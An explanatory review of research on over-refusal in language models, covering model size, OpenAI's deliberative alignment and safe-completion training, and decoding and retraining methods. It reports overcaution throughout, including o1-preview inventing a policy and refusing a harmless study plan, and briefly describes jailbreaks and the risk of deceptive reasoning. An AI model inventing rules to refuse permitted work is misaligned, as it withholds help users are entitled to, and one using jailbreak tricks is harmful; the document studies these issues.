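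On OR-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3.1 8B mostly because it was more permissive. It refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts, against 3.67% for the smaller model, but it also complied with about 29 of the 655 toxic prompts, against about 3. Discrimination barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.5, while the threshold for refusing rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Comparing the two sizes on harmless refusals alone could therefore make the larger model seem better at understanding prompts than it is.

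On ToxiGen, by contrast, over-refusal fell from 8.6% to 2.0% and harmful compliance fell from 0.11% to 0.05%, which looks like a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful-compliance figures are weak evidence, though, because the two judge models' results for Llama 3.1 8B on this test differed tenfold. The figures in the table also come from Llama 3.3 70B as judge, so that model graded its own answers. If it graded them too leniently, harmful compliance on OR-Bench rose even more than the table shows. Llama 3.3 is also a later release than Llama 3.1, so Meta may have changed the training or the rules as well as the model's size.

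### Newer models of the same size

The audit also compares three generations of small Llama and Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal on ToxiGen rose from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the Qwen models stayed at about 3%. They take this as a sign that each family's refusal behavior persists from one generation to the next.

The evidence for Llama is weaker than that suggests. Over-refusal on ToxiGen rose sharply to 17.08% in Llama 3 8B, then halved in the next version. On the other three tests, over-refusal fell between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It dropped from 10.38% to 3.67% on OR-Bench, and from 8.87% to 0.53% on BOLD, a set of harmless prompts from Wikipedia about people and groups.

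The statistical test of the difference between the families is also inconclusive (F = 5.73, p = 0.07). It uses only six over-refusal rates, one for each small Llama and Qwen model on ToxiGen. Llama refused more than Qwen throughout, and its rates varied much more between models. Al Hasan and Biswas report a variance of 0.12 among the Qwen rates, while the variance among the three Llama rates works out at about 31.

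The small increase from 7B to 8B can't plausibly explain why Llama 3.1 8B refused so much less than Llama 2 7B on most tests. Greater capability could still explain part of the improvement, because a newer 8B model can interpret requests better than an older one if it was trained on more or better text. Better safety training could also explain part of it, as it can when a developer retrains one model. All six models in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the audit can't show whether large models changed in the same way.

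### How larger models treat harmful requests

*Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models refused harmful programming requests slightly more often (r = 0.21) and gave slightly fewer harmful answers (r = −0.27). The study gave 70 models 509 such requests, including requests for malware, and compared the answers with model size wherever the developer had disclosed it. If larger models over-refused less only because they were more permissive, they should have refused fewer of these requests.

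Both correlations are weak. Size accounts for about 4% of the variation in refusals and 7% of the variation in harmful answers. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded requests that could have an innocent purpose, so their study can't measure over-refusal. The sample also mixes developers with very different policies. It includes versions of open models that other people retrained to stop them refusing, and these mostly gave more harmful answers than the originals. The study is some evidence against the idea that larger models are generally more permissive, but it doesn't compare models of different sizes under the same policy.

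How models refuse also has no consistent relationship with size. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts and recorded features of their refusals, such as apologies, moral criticism and offers of other help. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per feature. Qwen3 8B and 32B differed by 8.7 points, and the share of refusals with an apology rose from 14% in the smaller model to 61% in the larger.

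Meta's two models probably sound so alike because Meta wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals for Llama 3 and made its safety data follow it. A developer can evidently teach a small model and a large one to refuse in much the same manner. Which requests a model refuses seems to depend more on its size, judging by Meta's experiment with data mixes. Li and colleagues' results can't settle that point, because they used only harmful prompts.

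### What the developer still decides

With the same safety recipe, a larger model can offer a better tradeoff between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, at least over the range of sizes Meta tested. The developer still has to decide how much of each error to accept. Meta found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity, and that the balance between adversarial and borderline examples was crucial for keeping false refusals low. Choices about safety data can easily outweigh a difference in size, as the gap between Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B suggests.

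A developer can also change the over-refusal rate after training. Meta tested its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, alone and with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Checking both requests and answers with Llama Guard raised the false refusal rate by 102% and reduced violations by at least 59% in 12 of the 13 categories of harm. Meta gave only relative changes, so the increase in false refusals may have been small in absolute terms.

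False refusals rose by 95% when the classifier checked only requests, but by 25% when it checked only answers. Checking answers also reduced violations by at least as much as checking requests in 10 of the 13 categories. An alarming question often has a harmless answer, so checking the answer gives the classifier more information.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, even without the classifier, the 405B model broke the safety policy much less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. Despite the model's large size, Meta still accepted extra false refusals in return for fewer violations.

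## OpenAI's o1: reasoning models judged by one written policy

OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in late 2024. Reasoning models work through a request in a long chain of thought before they answer. Meta's Llama 3 experiment tested whether size reduces false refusals, and o1 offers a way to test whether reasoning does. OpenAI also trained o1 on the text of its safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment, and then scored old and new models against the same written policy.

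Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deliberative Alignment* that earlier chat models made many of their safety mistakes for two reasons. The models had to answer at once, however difficult the case, and they had to infer the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples because they were never given the rules.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's written policy describes which requests the model should answer, refuse or meet with a safe completion in areas such as self-harm, harassment and illicit behaviour. It also sets the style of the reply. A refusal, for example, should contain a short apology and no advice to seek professional help. The detailed rules for a single area are 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so OpenAI pairs each training request with the full rules for its own area and only a summary of the others.

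The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. This model receives a request together with the policy, and instructions to cite the relevant passages while it decides how to respond.
2. A second model, which also has the policy in front of it, judges the answers and the reasoning behind them. It scores each one several times and the lowest score counts, since any single reading may overlook a problem. OpenAI keeps only the examples with high scores.
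3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model thereby learns to recall the rules without having them in front of it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests and the judge, again with the policy, rewards answers that comply with it. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning directly could encourage the model to write deceptive reasoning.

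An early version, o1-preview, went through the first three steps. OpenAI added the judge's rewards for o1 and for o3-mini, a smaller model released in January 2025.

The method seems to teach models the rules. Guan and colleagues checked how often a small o1-type model referred to the right part of the policy in its reasoning. When the correct response was a refusal, the model did so 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a version without safety training. When the correct response was simply to help, the figures were 54% and 9%.

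### Fewer errors of both kinds

Guan and colleagues compared these models with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, which answers without reasoning first. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless XSTest prompts | 0.88 | 0.976 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Transforms text the user supplied | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
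| Answers other requests the policy allows | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Responds safely to difficult forbidden requests | 0.80 | 0.934 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Resists jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Jailbreaks are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, such as putting a forbidden request into code. StrongREJECT applies 35 of them to each of 60 forbidden requests. Its score counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, so it is close to a worst case.

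OpenAI replaced all four models long ago, so the scores are a poor guide to what users encounter today. The comparison is still useful as an experiment because o1 beat GPT-4o on every row of the table, refusing fewer harmless requests and giving fewer unsafe answers.

### The transformation exception

The largest gain came on requests to transform text. OpenAI's policy lets a model translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even if the model would have to refuse to write that text itself. One of OpenAI's examples is a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. The model may translate the question, because that only gives the user their own question in another language, but it must not answer it in either language.

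GPT-4o carried out 28% of such requests and o1 carried out 89%. To get them right, a model has to separate the task (translation) from the text it is working on, and it has to know that the exception exists. Reasoning plausibly helps a model separate the two, but a model can't learn about the exception by reasoning alone. A careful person who had never read OpenAI's policy might well decline to translate some of the material.

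### Could a looser threshold explain the results?

The threshold model can be used to estimate how many more unsafe answers a looser threshold alone would have produced. GPT-4o refused 12% of the XSTest prompts and gave unsafe answers to 20% of the difficult forbidden requests, so its discrimination was about 2.0. If OpenAI had only loosened GPT-4o's threshold until it refused 7% of the XSTest prompts, as o1 did, its unsafe answers would have risen to about 29%. o1 gave unsafe answers to 10%, so its discrimination was about 2.8. These estimates are rough because the harmless and harmful prompts come from different tests.

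Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely refused harmless requests but had very weak protection against harmful ones. It scored 0.94 on XSTest, slightly better than o1, but only 0.05 on StrongREJECT.

Tests by outside experts support the same conclusion. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how these experts tried to draw harmful answers from three models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of their queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. Some of the queries didn't deserve a refusal, so these figures include both correct and mistaken refusals. Still, if o1 had just been more permissive than GPT-4o, it should have refused fewer queries.

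### Were the rules really the same?

Guan and colleagues judged every model by one policy, but OpenAI may not have trained every model on it. The transformation exception appears in the Model Spec, the rules for model behaviour that OpenAI published in May 2024, and it isn't clear whether GPT-4o's training covered it. If it didn't, GPT-4o was following older rules when it refused to translate, and part of the jump from 28% to 89% came from training on new rules.

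OpenAI changed its guidelines for safe completions between o1-preview and o1, then scored both models by the new version. On self-harm, o1-preview's replies followed the required style 1% of the time, and o1's did so 92% of the time. Guan and colleagues say a key reason was that o1-preview had never been trained on the new guidelines. The same applies to GPT-4o, which scored 4%. These scores measure style, not refusals, but they show how badly an older model can do when judged by rules it was never trained on.

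This problem affects XSTest much less, since hardly any policy would forbid its prompts. But the improvement there is also much smaller, which weakens the case that o1 understood requests better. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is five percentage points, or 12 or 13 prompts if OpenAI used all 250. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports an even smaller gap, with GPT-4o answering 92.4% of the prompts and o1 94%, a difference of four prompts.

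The two documents probably disagree because OpenAI updated GPT-4o in between. The o3-mini card, which gives results for the latest version of each older model, has the same GPT-4o scores as Guan and colleagues on both tests. In these results, GPT-4o answered 88% of XSTest prompts, down from 92.4% in the o1 card, and responded safely to 80% of the difficult forbidden requests, up from 71.3%. Under the threshold model, its discrimination stayed at about 2.0 and its threshold fell from 1.4 to 1.2, which suggests that GPT-4o had become more cautious, unless OpenAI changed the tests or the grading. Much of o1's advantage on XSTest in the later comparison may therefore come from a stricter GPT-4o.

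Even in the o1 card, o1 has better discrimination than GPT-4o, at about 3.0 against 2.0. But nearly all of the improvement was in safety. Unsafe answers to the difficult requests fell from 28.7% to 8%, while false refusals on XSTest fell only from 7.6% to 6%.

Requests that combine text and images are the exception. GPT-4o answered 48% of the harmless ones and o1 answered 96%, but unsafe answers to harmful ones rose from 1% to 4%, so OpenAI evidently gave up a little safety. Loosening GPT-4o's threshold enough to match o1 on harmless requests would have raised unsafe answers to about 30%, so most of the improvement must have come from being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Reasoning may not have produced that improvement. GPT-4o's high refusal rate suggests that its safety training for images was poor, and better training data might have fixed much of that in a model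 that didn't reason.

### Does the reasoning itself reduce false refusals?

OpenAI changed the safety training and added reasoning at the same time, so comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't separate their effects. Two further experiments by Guan and colleagues come closer to separating them.

In the first experiment, Guan and colleagues let o1 spend more or less computation on its chain of thought. With more computation, it resisted jailbreaks better and more often followed the complicated style rules for medical and legal advice. Over-refusal on OpenAI's internal test barely changed. They suggest that the tasks that improved were harder for the model. If so, a short chain of thought may be enough to recognise most harmless requests. The experiment rules out a benefit from longer reasoning on this test, but it doesn't show how o1 would do with no reasoning at all, so some reasoning may still help.

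The second experiment was an ablation, which tests what each part of a method does by removing it. Guan and colleagues trained a variant of o1-mini with safety data in the fine-tuning stage, the reinforcement learning stage, both or neither. Using safety data in both stages made the model much safer than using none, but also increased over-refusal.

This is less damaging to deliberative alignment than it sounds, because almost any safety training will add some false refusals to a model that had little reason to refuse anything before. It would be more useful to know whether deliberative alignment adds fewer of them than ordinary safety training would for the same gain in safety. OpenAI would need to train the same reasoning model both ways to find out, and the ablation didn't include a version with ordinary training. The ablation does show that the fall in over-refusal from GPT-4o to o1 can't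 be a simple effect of adding safety data.

The difference between o1-preview and o1 also casts doubt on the idea that more of this training always helps. Only o1 received the judge's rewards during reinforcement learning. It did much better than o1-preview on jailbreaks and transformations, but it refused 7% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 2.4% for o1-preview, and scored slightly worse on the difficult forbidden requests. Many other things may have changed between the two models, so the judge's rewards may not be the cause.

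Reasoning can produce false refusals that a quicker model might avoid. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to artificial prompts, looking for deception. In only 0.09% of cases, the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. The monitor was rudimentary and had been 92% accurate on a small test set. In an example from the o1 card, a user wants a study plan for a university application. The model reasons that universities warn applicants against using AI to cheat, concludes that writing the plan would be a kind of academic doping, and refuses, although OpenAI has no such rule.

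### Evidence from open reasoning models

More recent studies of open models suggest that the choice of safety training matters more than whether the model reasons. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models without safety training refused harmless requests substantially less often than most of the safety-trained versions. They refused less because they used their reasoning to solve whatever problem the user set, harmful or not. They also gave many harmful answers, as the DeepSeek R1 models did in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

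The 2026 study also varied the amount of safety data while keeping the training method the same. Its safety-trained model over-refused noticeably with 500 examples but hardly at all with 3,000, with little loss in its other abilities. The study suggests that the larger set may have contained a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests, which helped the model judge new ones. The model was already reasoning in both cases, so the improvement came from better training data.

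The same reasoning model can become permissive or overcautious depending on its safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared two existing safety training methods, SafeChain and R2D, on six open reasoning models. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D made the models refuse most harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too.

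The study's proposed method has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts its chain of thought. This kept refusals of harmful requests high and false refusals relatively low, although some over-refusal remained. The result casts some doubt on the view that thinking a request through prevents false refusals, because the model makes its safety decision before doing any of that thinking.

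*AdvChain* (2025) studied reasoning that goes wrong partway through. It found that conventional safety training left reasoning models overcautious on XSTest and a second set of harmless prompts. Over-refusal was much lower in models trained on examples in which the reasoning hesitates over a harmless request and then corrects itself. As with o1-preview's invented policies, a longer chain of thought gave the model more chances to find a reason to refuse, and the model needed training to recover.

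All three studies promote methods that their authors developed. The two that name their models in this comparison used small ones, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The studies are better evidence that reasoning models can over-refuse badly than that any particular method fixes the problem.

### OpenAI's later reasoning models

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI's next models did not improve on o1, though they should have if reasoning steadily reduced false refusals. The table shows the share of harmless requests each model answered, according to the system cards OpenAI publishes with its models.

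| System card | Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | XSTest | GPT-4o, 92.4% | o1, 94% |
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI's standard test | GPT-4o, 91% | o1, 93% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | XSTest | GPT-4o, 88% | o3-mini, 88% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | OpenAI's standard test | GPT-4o, 90% | o3-mini, 92% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI's standard test | o1, 86% | o3, 84% |

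On XSTest, o3-mini only tied with GPT-4o and did worse than the older o1-mini, which answered 95%. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes both models as roughly on par with o1, and o4-mini answered 81% of the harmless requests. Scores can be safely compared only within a row, because o1's score on the standard test fell from 93% to 86% between two cards, so OpenAI must have changed the model, the test or the grading.

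After that, OpenAI's main published tests focused on harmful requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scores its tests of disallowed content only by whether the answers are unsafe. With GPT-5, OpenAI also moved from flat refusals to safe completions, which makes refusals harder to count. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again uses unsafe answers as the primary measure in its tests with challenging prompts. A model that refused everything could do well on these tests, so they can't show whether over-refusal fell.

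The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use ChatGPT that way. Most users now get little reasoning, whatever effect it has on false refusals.

OpenAI has also tightened the safeguards around its models. It estimates that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards hinder some harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

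OpenAI again published results on false refusals in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that Astra does better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. According to OpenAI, Astra handles harmful requests more safely, refuses fewer harmless ones and adds fewer judgmental caveats. As with o1, this pattern is evidence against a looser threshold being the whole explanation. But OpenAI shows the comparison in a chart without stating the rates. It had also changed the models' training as well as their abilities, so the result is no better evidence than o1's of what reasoning contributes.

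OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. For those users, Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests, meaning requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A security researcher flagged by mistake could therefore get more refusals than another user who asks the same questions.

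## Fewer false refusals from retraining the same model

OpenAI changed o1's safety training and its reasoning at the same time. A cleaner test keeps the underlying model fixed and changes only its refusal training or the way it selects each word. If the model then refuses fewer harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones, the improvement can't come from a larger model or a looser threshold.

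In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI compares the safety training it introduced with GPT-5 to the old training on the same base model.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

Under the old method, the model decided whether a request was acceptable and then either complied fully or refused. Its decision depended much on how the user came across. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the wording was slightly blunter. Both versions sought the same information, so at least one of the replies was presumably a mistake.

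Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It starts from deliberative alignment, the method behind o1, but the first examples now teach three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders then score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s):

reward = h × s

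A serious breach of the policy has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A minor breach loses only part of the reward. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative or a clear reason for declining. The scores in this example are invented:

| Reply | Harmless request (h × s) | Dual-use request (h × s) |
|---|---|---|
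| Flat refusal | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Partial answer | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Full answer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

A flat refusal is completely safe but scores badly in both columns, so the training pushes the model towards full answers where they are harmless and partial answers where full ones would be harmful.

### One base model trained both ways

For the controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and were meant to differ only in the kind of safety training. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

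Outside reviewers then judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The new training made the same base model more helpful and, if anything, slightly safer. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. The lead in helpfulness was almost as large in the controlled pair (23 points) as between o3 and GPT-5 (24 points). That suggests the change in training could account for most of GPT-5's advantage on these prompts, although the two margins come from comparisons between different models and may not be additive.

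It is less clear how much of this was a fall in over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness scores, not the share of harmless requests that each version refused. An automatic grader rated answers to about 9,000 prompts on a scale from 1 (a flat refusal, for example) to 4 (a full answer). In the controlled pair, scores rose only slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. They rose by more than a point on malicious prompts, where declining is often correct and the new version declined more usefully. More informative refusals may be an improvement, but they don't reduce the number of false refusals.

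The biology results are more relevant to harmless users. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the safe-completion version was as safe as the other version and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. A researcher with a legitimate question would probably have noticed the difference.

### A better skill, a looser rule or a different count

OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The model now considers whether its answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Any fall in refusals of such questions is therefore at least partly due to looser rules.

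The new rules aren't looser everywhere, though. GPT-5 declined to give the pyrotechnic specifications that o3 had supplied, and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead. Under the policy, the model must also refuse a user who states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues don't say whether both versions in the controlled pair learned from the rewritten rules. But the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement of what was dangerous. If looser rules alone had made the new version more helpful, the reviewers should have rated its answers less safe, and they didn't. The one exception was in the automatic grading, where safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly mild.

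A model can be good or bad, under the same rules, at writing a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. The measured refusal rate also depends on whether such answers count as refusals. Suppose an old model flatly refuses 20 of 100 borderline prompts, and a new one flatly refuses 5 and responds to 15 with an explanation and some alternatives. The refusal rate is still 20% if those 15 responses count as refusals, but falls to 5% if they don't. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that deliberately keeps the refusal boundary where it was and only makes the replies more constructive. If constructive replies don't count as refusals, even this method could appear to reduce over-refusal.

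### Changing only how the model picks its words

With open models, researchers can leave the trained model unchanged. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) changed only decoding, the step in which a model picks each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. They noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, the opening of a helpful answer is usually still on the list. Asked about killing someone in a video game, Qwen3 8B had a 61% chance of beginning with "I", the start of a refusal, and a 0.4% chance of beginning with "Sure", the start of a helpful answer.

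Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the request twice, once normally and once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!"
2. Compare the two sets of scores to find which tokens the instruction to refuse makes more likely. These form a refusal distribution.
3. Check whether both runs have the same favourite token and whether the normal run is at least 90% as confident in its favourite as the other run is.
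4. If both conditions hold, the model was probably going to refuse anyway, so add the refusal distribution. Otherwise subtract it.

In symbols, the adjusted score of a token is

P(token, with the refusal prompt) ± 4.5 × refusal distribution(token)

The adjustment applies only to the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the model refuses. When Qi and colleagues subtracted the refusal distribution in the video game example, the probability of "I" dropped to about zero, while "Kill" rose to 90% and "Sure" to 10%.

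The table gives average results for Llama 3 8B on three sets of harmless prompts and three sets of malicious ones. The last two columns are calculated from those averages using the threshold model.

| | Over-refusal | Malicious prompts refused | Discrimination (d) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.57% | 99.28% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Prompt meant to reduce over-refusal | 46.36% | 98.69% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
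| Always subtracting | 10.02% | 95.40% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive method | 16.62% | 99.10% | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Always subtracting does little more than loosen the threshold. It cuts over-refusal the most, but the model also answers several times as many malicious prompts. The adaptive method removes about half of the original false refusals with almost no loss of safety. Since the weights are the same in every row, Llama 3 8B must already have contained some information about which prompts were harmless that ordinary decoding did not use.

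Refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, fell from 98.85% to 97.31%, but a gain on another test made up for most of that loss in the average. Over-refusal fell less in the other two models, from 41.2% to 33.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 14.8% to 7.9% in Qwen3 8B, but both refused slightly more malicious prompts than before.

The prompt that backfired, which came from earlier work on reducing exaggerated caution, also raised over-refusal in Qwen3 and barely lowered it in Gemma 2. Telling a model not to over-refuse evidently doesn't work as well as changing how it decides what to refuse.

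### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported that false refusals rose with the share of safety data in training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why safety training produces so many false refusals, even if the model has the information to avoid them. They fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training went on, refusal rates for harmful and borderline prompts rose together. In the smallest model, even the probability of refusing an ordinary request, such as describing how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% for a while.

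Training a model on one prompt also changes its behaviour on others. Lu and colleagues approximate the effect of learning to refuse prompt A on the chance of refusing prompt B as

change in P(refuse B) ∝ K(A, B)

Here K measures how much the training updates for the two prompts overlap. They found that K was high between harmful and borderline prompts and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Training the model to refuse a request to kill a person therefore also trains it, to some extent, to refuse a request to kill a Python process.

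Contrastive refinement reduces false refusals by adding a short stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts to train the model to represent the two groups differently at a layer about halfway through the network. On Llama 3 8B, the method raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 59% to 85%, while the share of harmful prompts that received safe responses fell from 93% to 91%.

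Lu and colleagues also ran a control that added the same harmless XSTest prompts to ordinary safety training. The model still answered only 59% of the OR-Bench prompts, and its safety score was also 91%. So the gain depended on how the training used the examples.

The retrained Llama model also became slightly worse at other things. Its score on a test of elementary science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a grader preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version only 46% of the time. This counts against the view that fewer false refusals are a by-product of greater general ability, because here false refusals fell while ability declined slightly.

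### Retraining Llama 2

Röttger and colleagues suspected in 2023 that Llama 2's safety data caused its false refusals, but they couldn't check without Meta's data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) didn't have that data either, but in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* they retrained Llama 2 on only 500 examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers, and 100 borderline requests with helpful answers.

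They tried ordinary fine-tuning on these examples and a more elaborate method called GOAL, which targets the same kind of spillover that Lu and colleagues describe. Fine-tuning computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction in which the model's weights should move. Gradients from harmful examples mostly point the same way, perhaps because refusals are so repetitive. GOAL finds the ten main directions they share and removes them from the gradient of each borderline example:

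new gradient = g − Pg

Here g is the original gradient and Pg is the part that lies along the refusal directions. The rest still trains the model to answer the borderline request, with less interference from what it is learning about refusing. GOAL also trains the model to keep harmful and borderline prompts apart in its final layer, because Chen and colleagues found that the two groups looked distinct in the middle layers but overlapped more and more after that.

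The table shows error rates for the two sizes of Llama 2 tested. OKTest is a set of 300 harmless prompts from a different source than the training examples.

| | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: over-refusal, hard OR-Bench | 73.5% | 34.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B: over-refusal, OKTest | 24.0% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 7B: unsafe answers, JailbreakBench | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 7B: unsafe answers, four other tests | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
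| 13B: over-refusal, hard OR-Bench | 80.0% | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| 13B: over-refusal, OKTest | 28.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 13B: unsafe answers, JailbreakBench | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 13B: unsafe answers, four other tests | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and GOAL added another 11 to 14 points on OR-Bench. Fine-tuning the 7B model took under ten minutes on a single graphics processor. The 13B model, though nearly twice as large, refused more of the hard OR-Bench prompts than the 7B model did, both before and after retraining.

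The 13B result is the clearest in this group, because over-refusal fell by half or more and unsafe answers didn't rise. The 7B result is more ambiguous, because it depends on which tests are used to measure harmful compliance. On the four tests other than JailbreakBench, ordinary fine-tuning raised unsafe answers from 1 to 11 out of 516. By that measure, discrimination hardly improved (2.3 to 2.4) and the model mostly became more permissive, whereas on JailbreakBench discrimination rose from 1.1 to 2.2. There were so few unsafe answers that a handful of prompts determines which interpretation looks right.

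Training on borderline examples doesn't always reduce over-refusal, either. Ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma 7B on the same 500 examples raised over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 37.8% to 41.9%, although it reduced over-refusal on three of the other four tests.

The retraining also relied on a more capable model, GPT-4o, to write the reference answers. Llama 2 was therefore partly learning from the judgement of a newer and better system, which Meta couldn't have used in 2023. More capable models may make better safety data possible, even when the model that learns from the data stays the same.

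### Training models to give both readings

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on stronger models. It used language models to write 16,000 harmless prompts in 44 sensitive categories. One model wrote prompts that looked harmful, and another judged whether they really were. The dataset includes only prompts that at least one test model refused and a further check found harmless. Human annotators then screened the prompts for the test set of about 1,100.

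The answers in the training set point out that the request has a safe reading and an unsafe one, respond to the safe one in detail, and then explain the concern about the other. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples plus 1,300 examples with answers of this kind. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 44.6% with general examples alone to 64.7% with both, and its scores on four sets of harmful prompts held steady or improved slightly.

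Those scores are weak evidence that the model got better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, because they count a safe partial answer as a success on both. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every request could score 100% on both kinds of prompt without distinguishing them at all, and this model was trained to give partial answers. The scores do show that it flatly refuses less often, which users would probably welcome.

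In the same study's tests of released models, counting partial answers as successes raised the scores of Microsoft's Phi-4 models by 30 to 40 points, but GPT-4o's by less than 15.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

These experiments suggest that part of the fall in over-refusal between model generations likely comes from better safety training rather than scale or looser rules. Retraining cut Llama 2's false refusals by more than half on the hard OR-Bench prompts. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3.1 8B refused about a third as many of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts as Llama 2 7B did. The tests differ, but better safety training could plausibly have produced much of that improvement even without a better base model.

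These results may not hold for frontier models. None of the open models that these studies retrained, or decoded in a new way, has more than 13 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both acknowledge that they didn't test large ones. Qi and colleagues expect their method to carry over because earlier work found no direct link between size and refusals. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent link among 29 models, with Llama 3.2 1B complying with 78% of their harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 405B with 56%. But a small model can do well on harmless prompts just by being permissive, and in Meta's experiment with Llama 3 data mixes, size did improve the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

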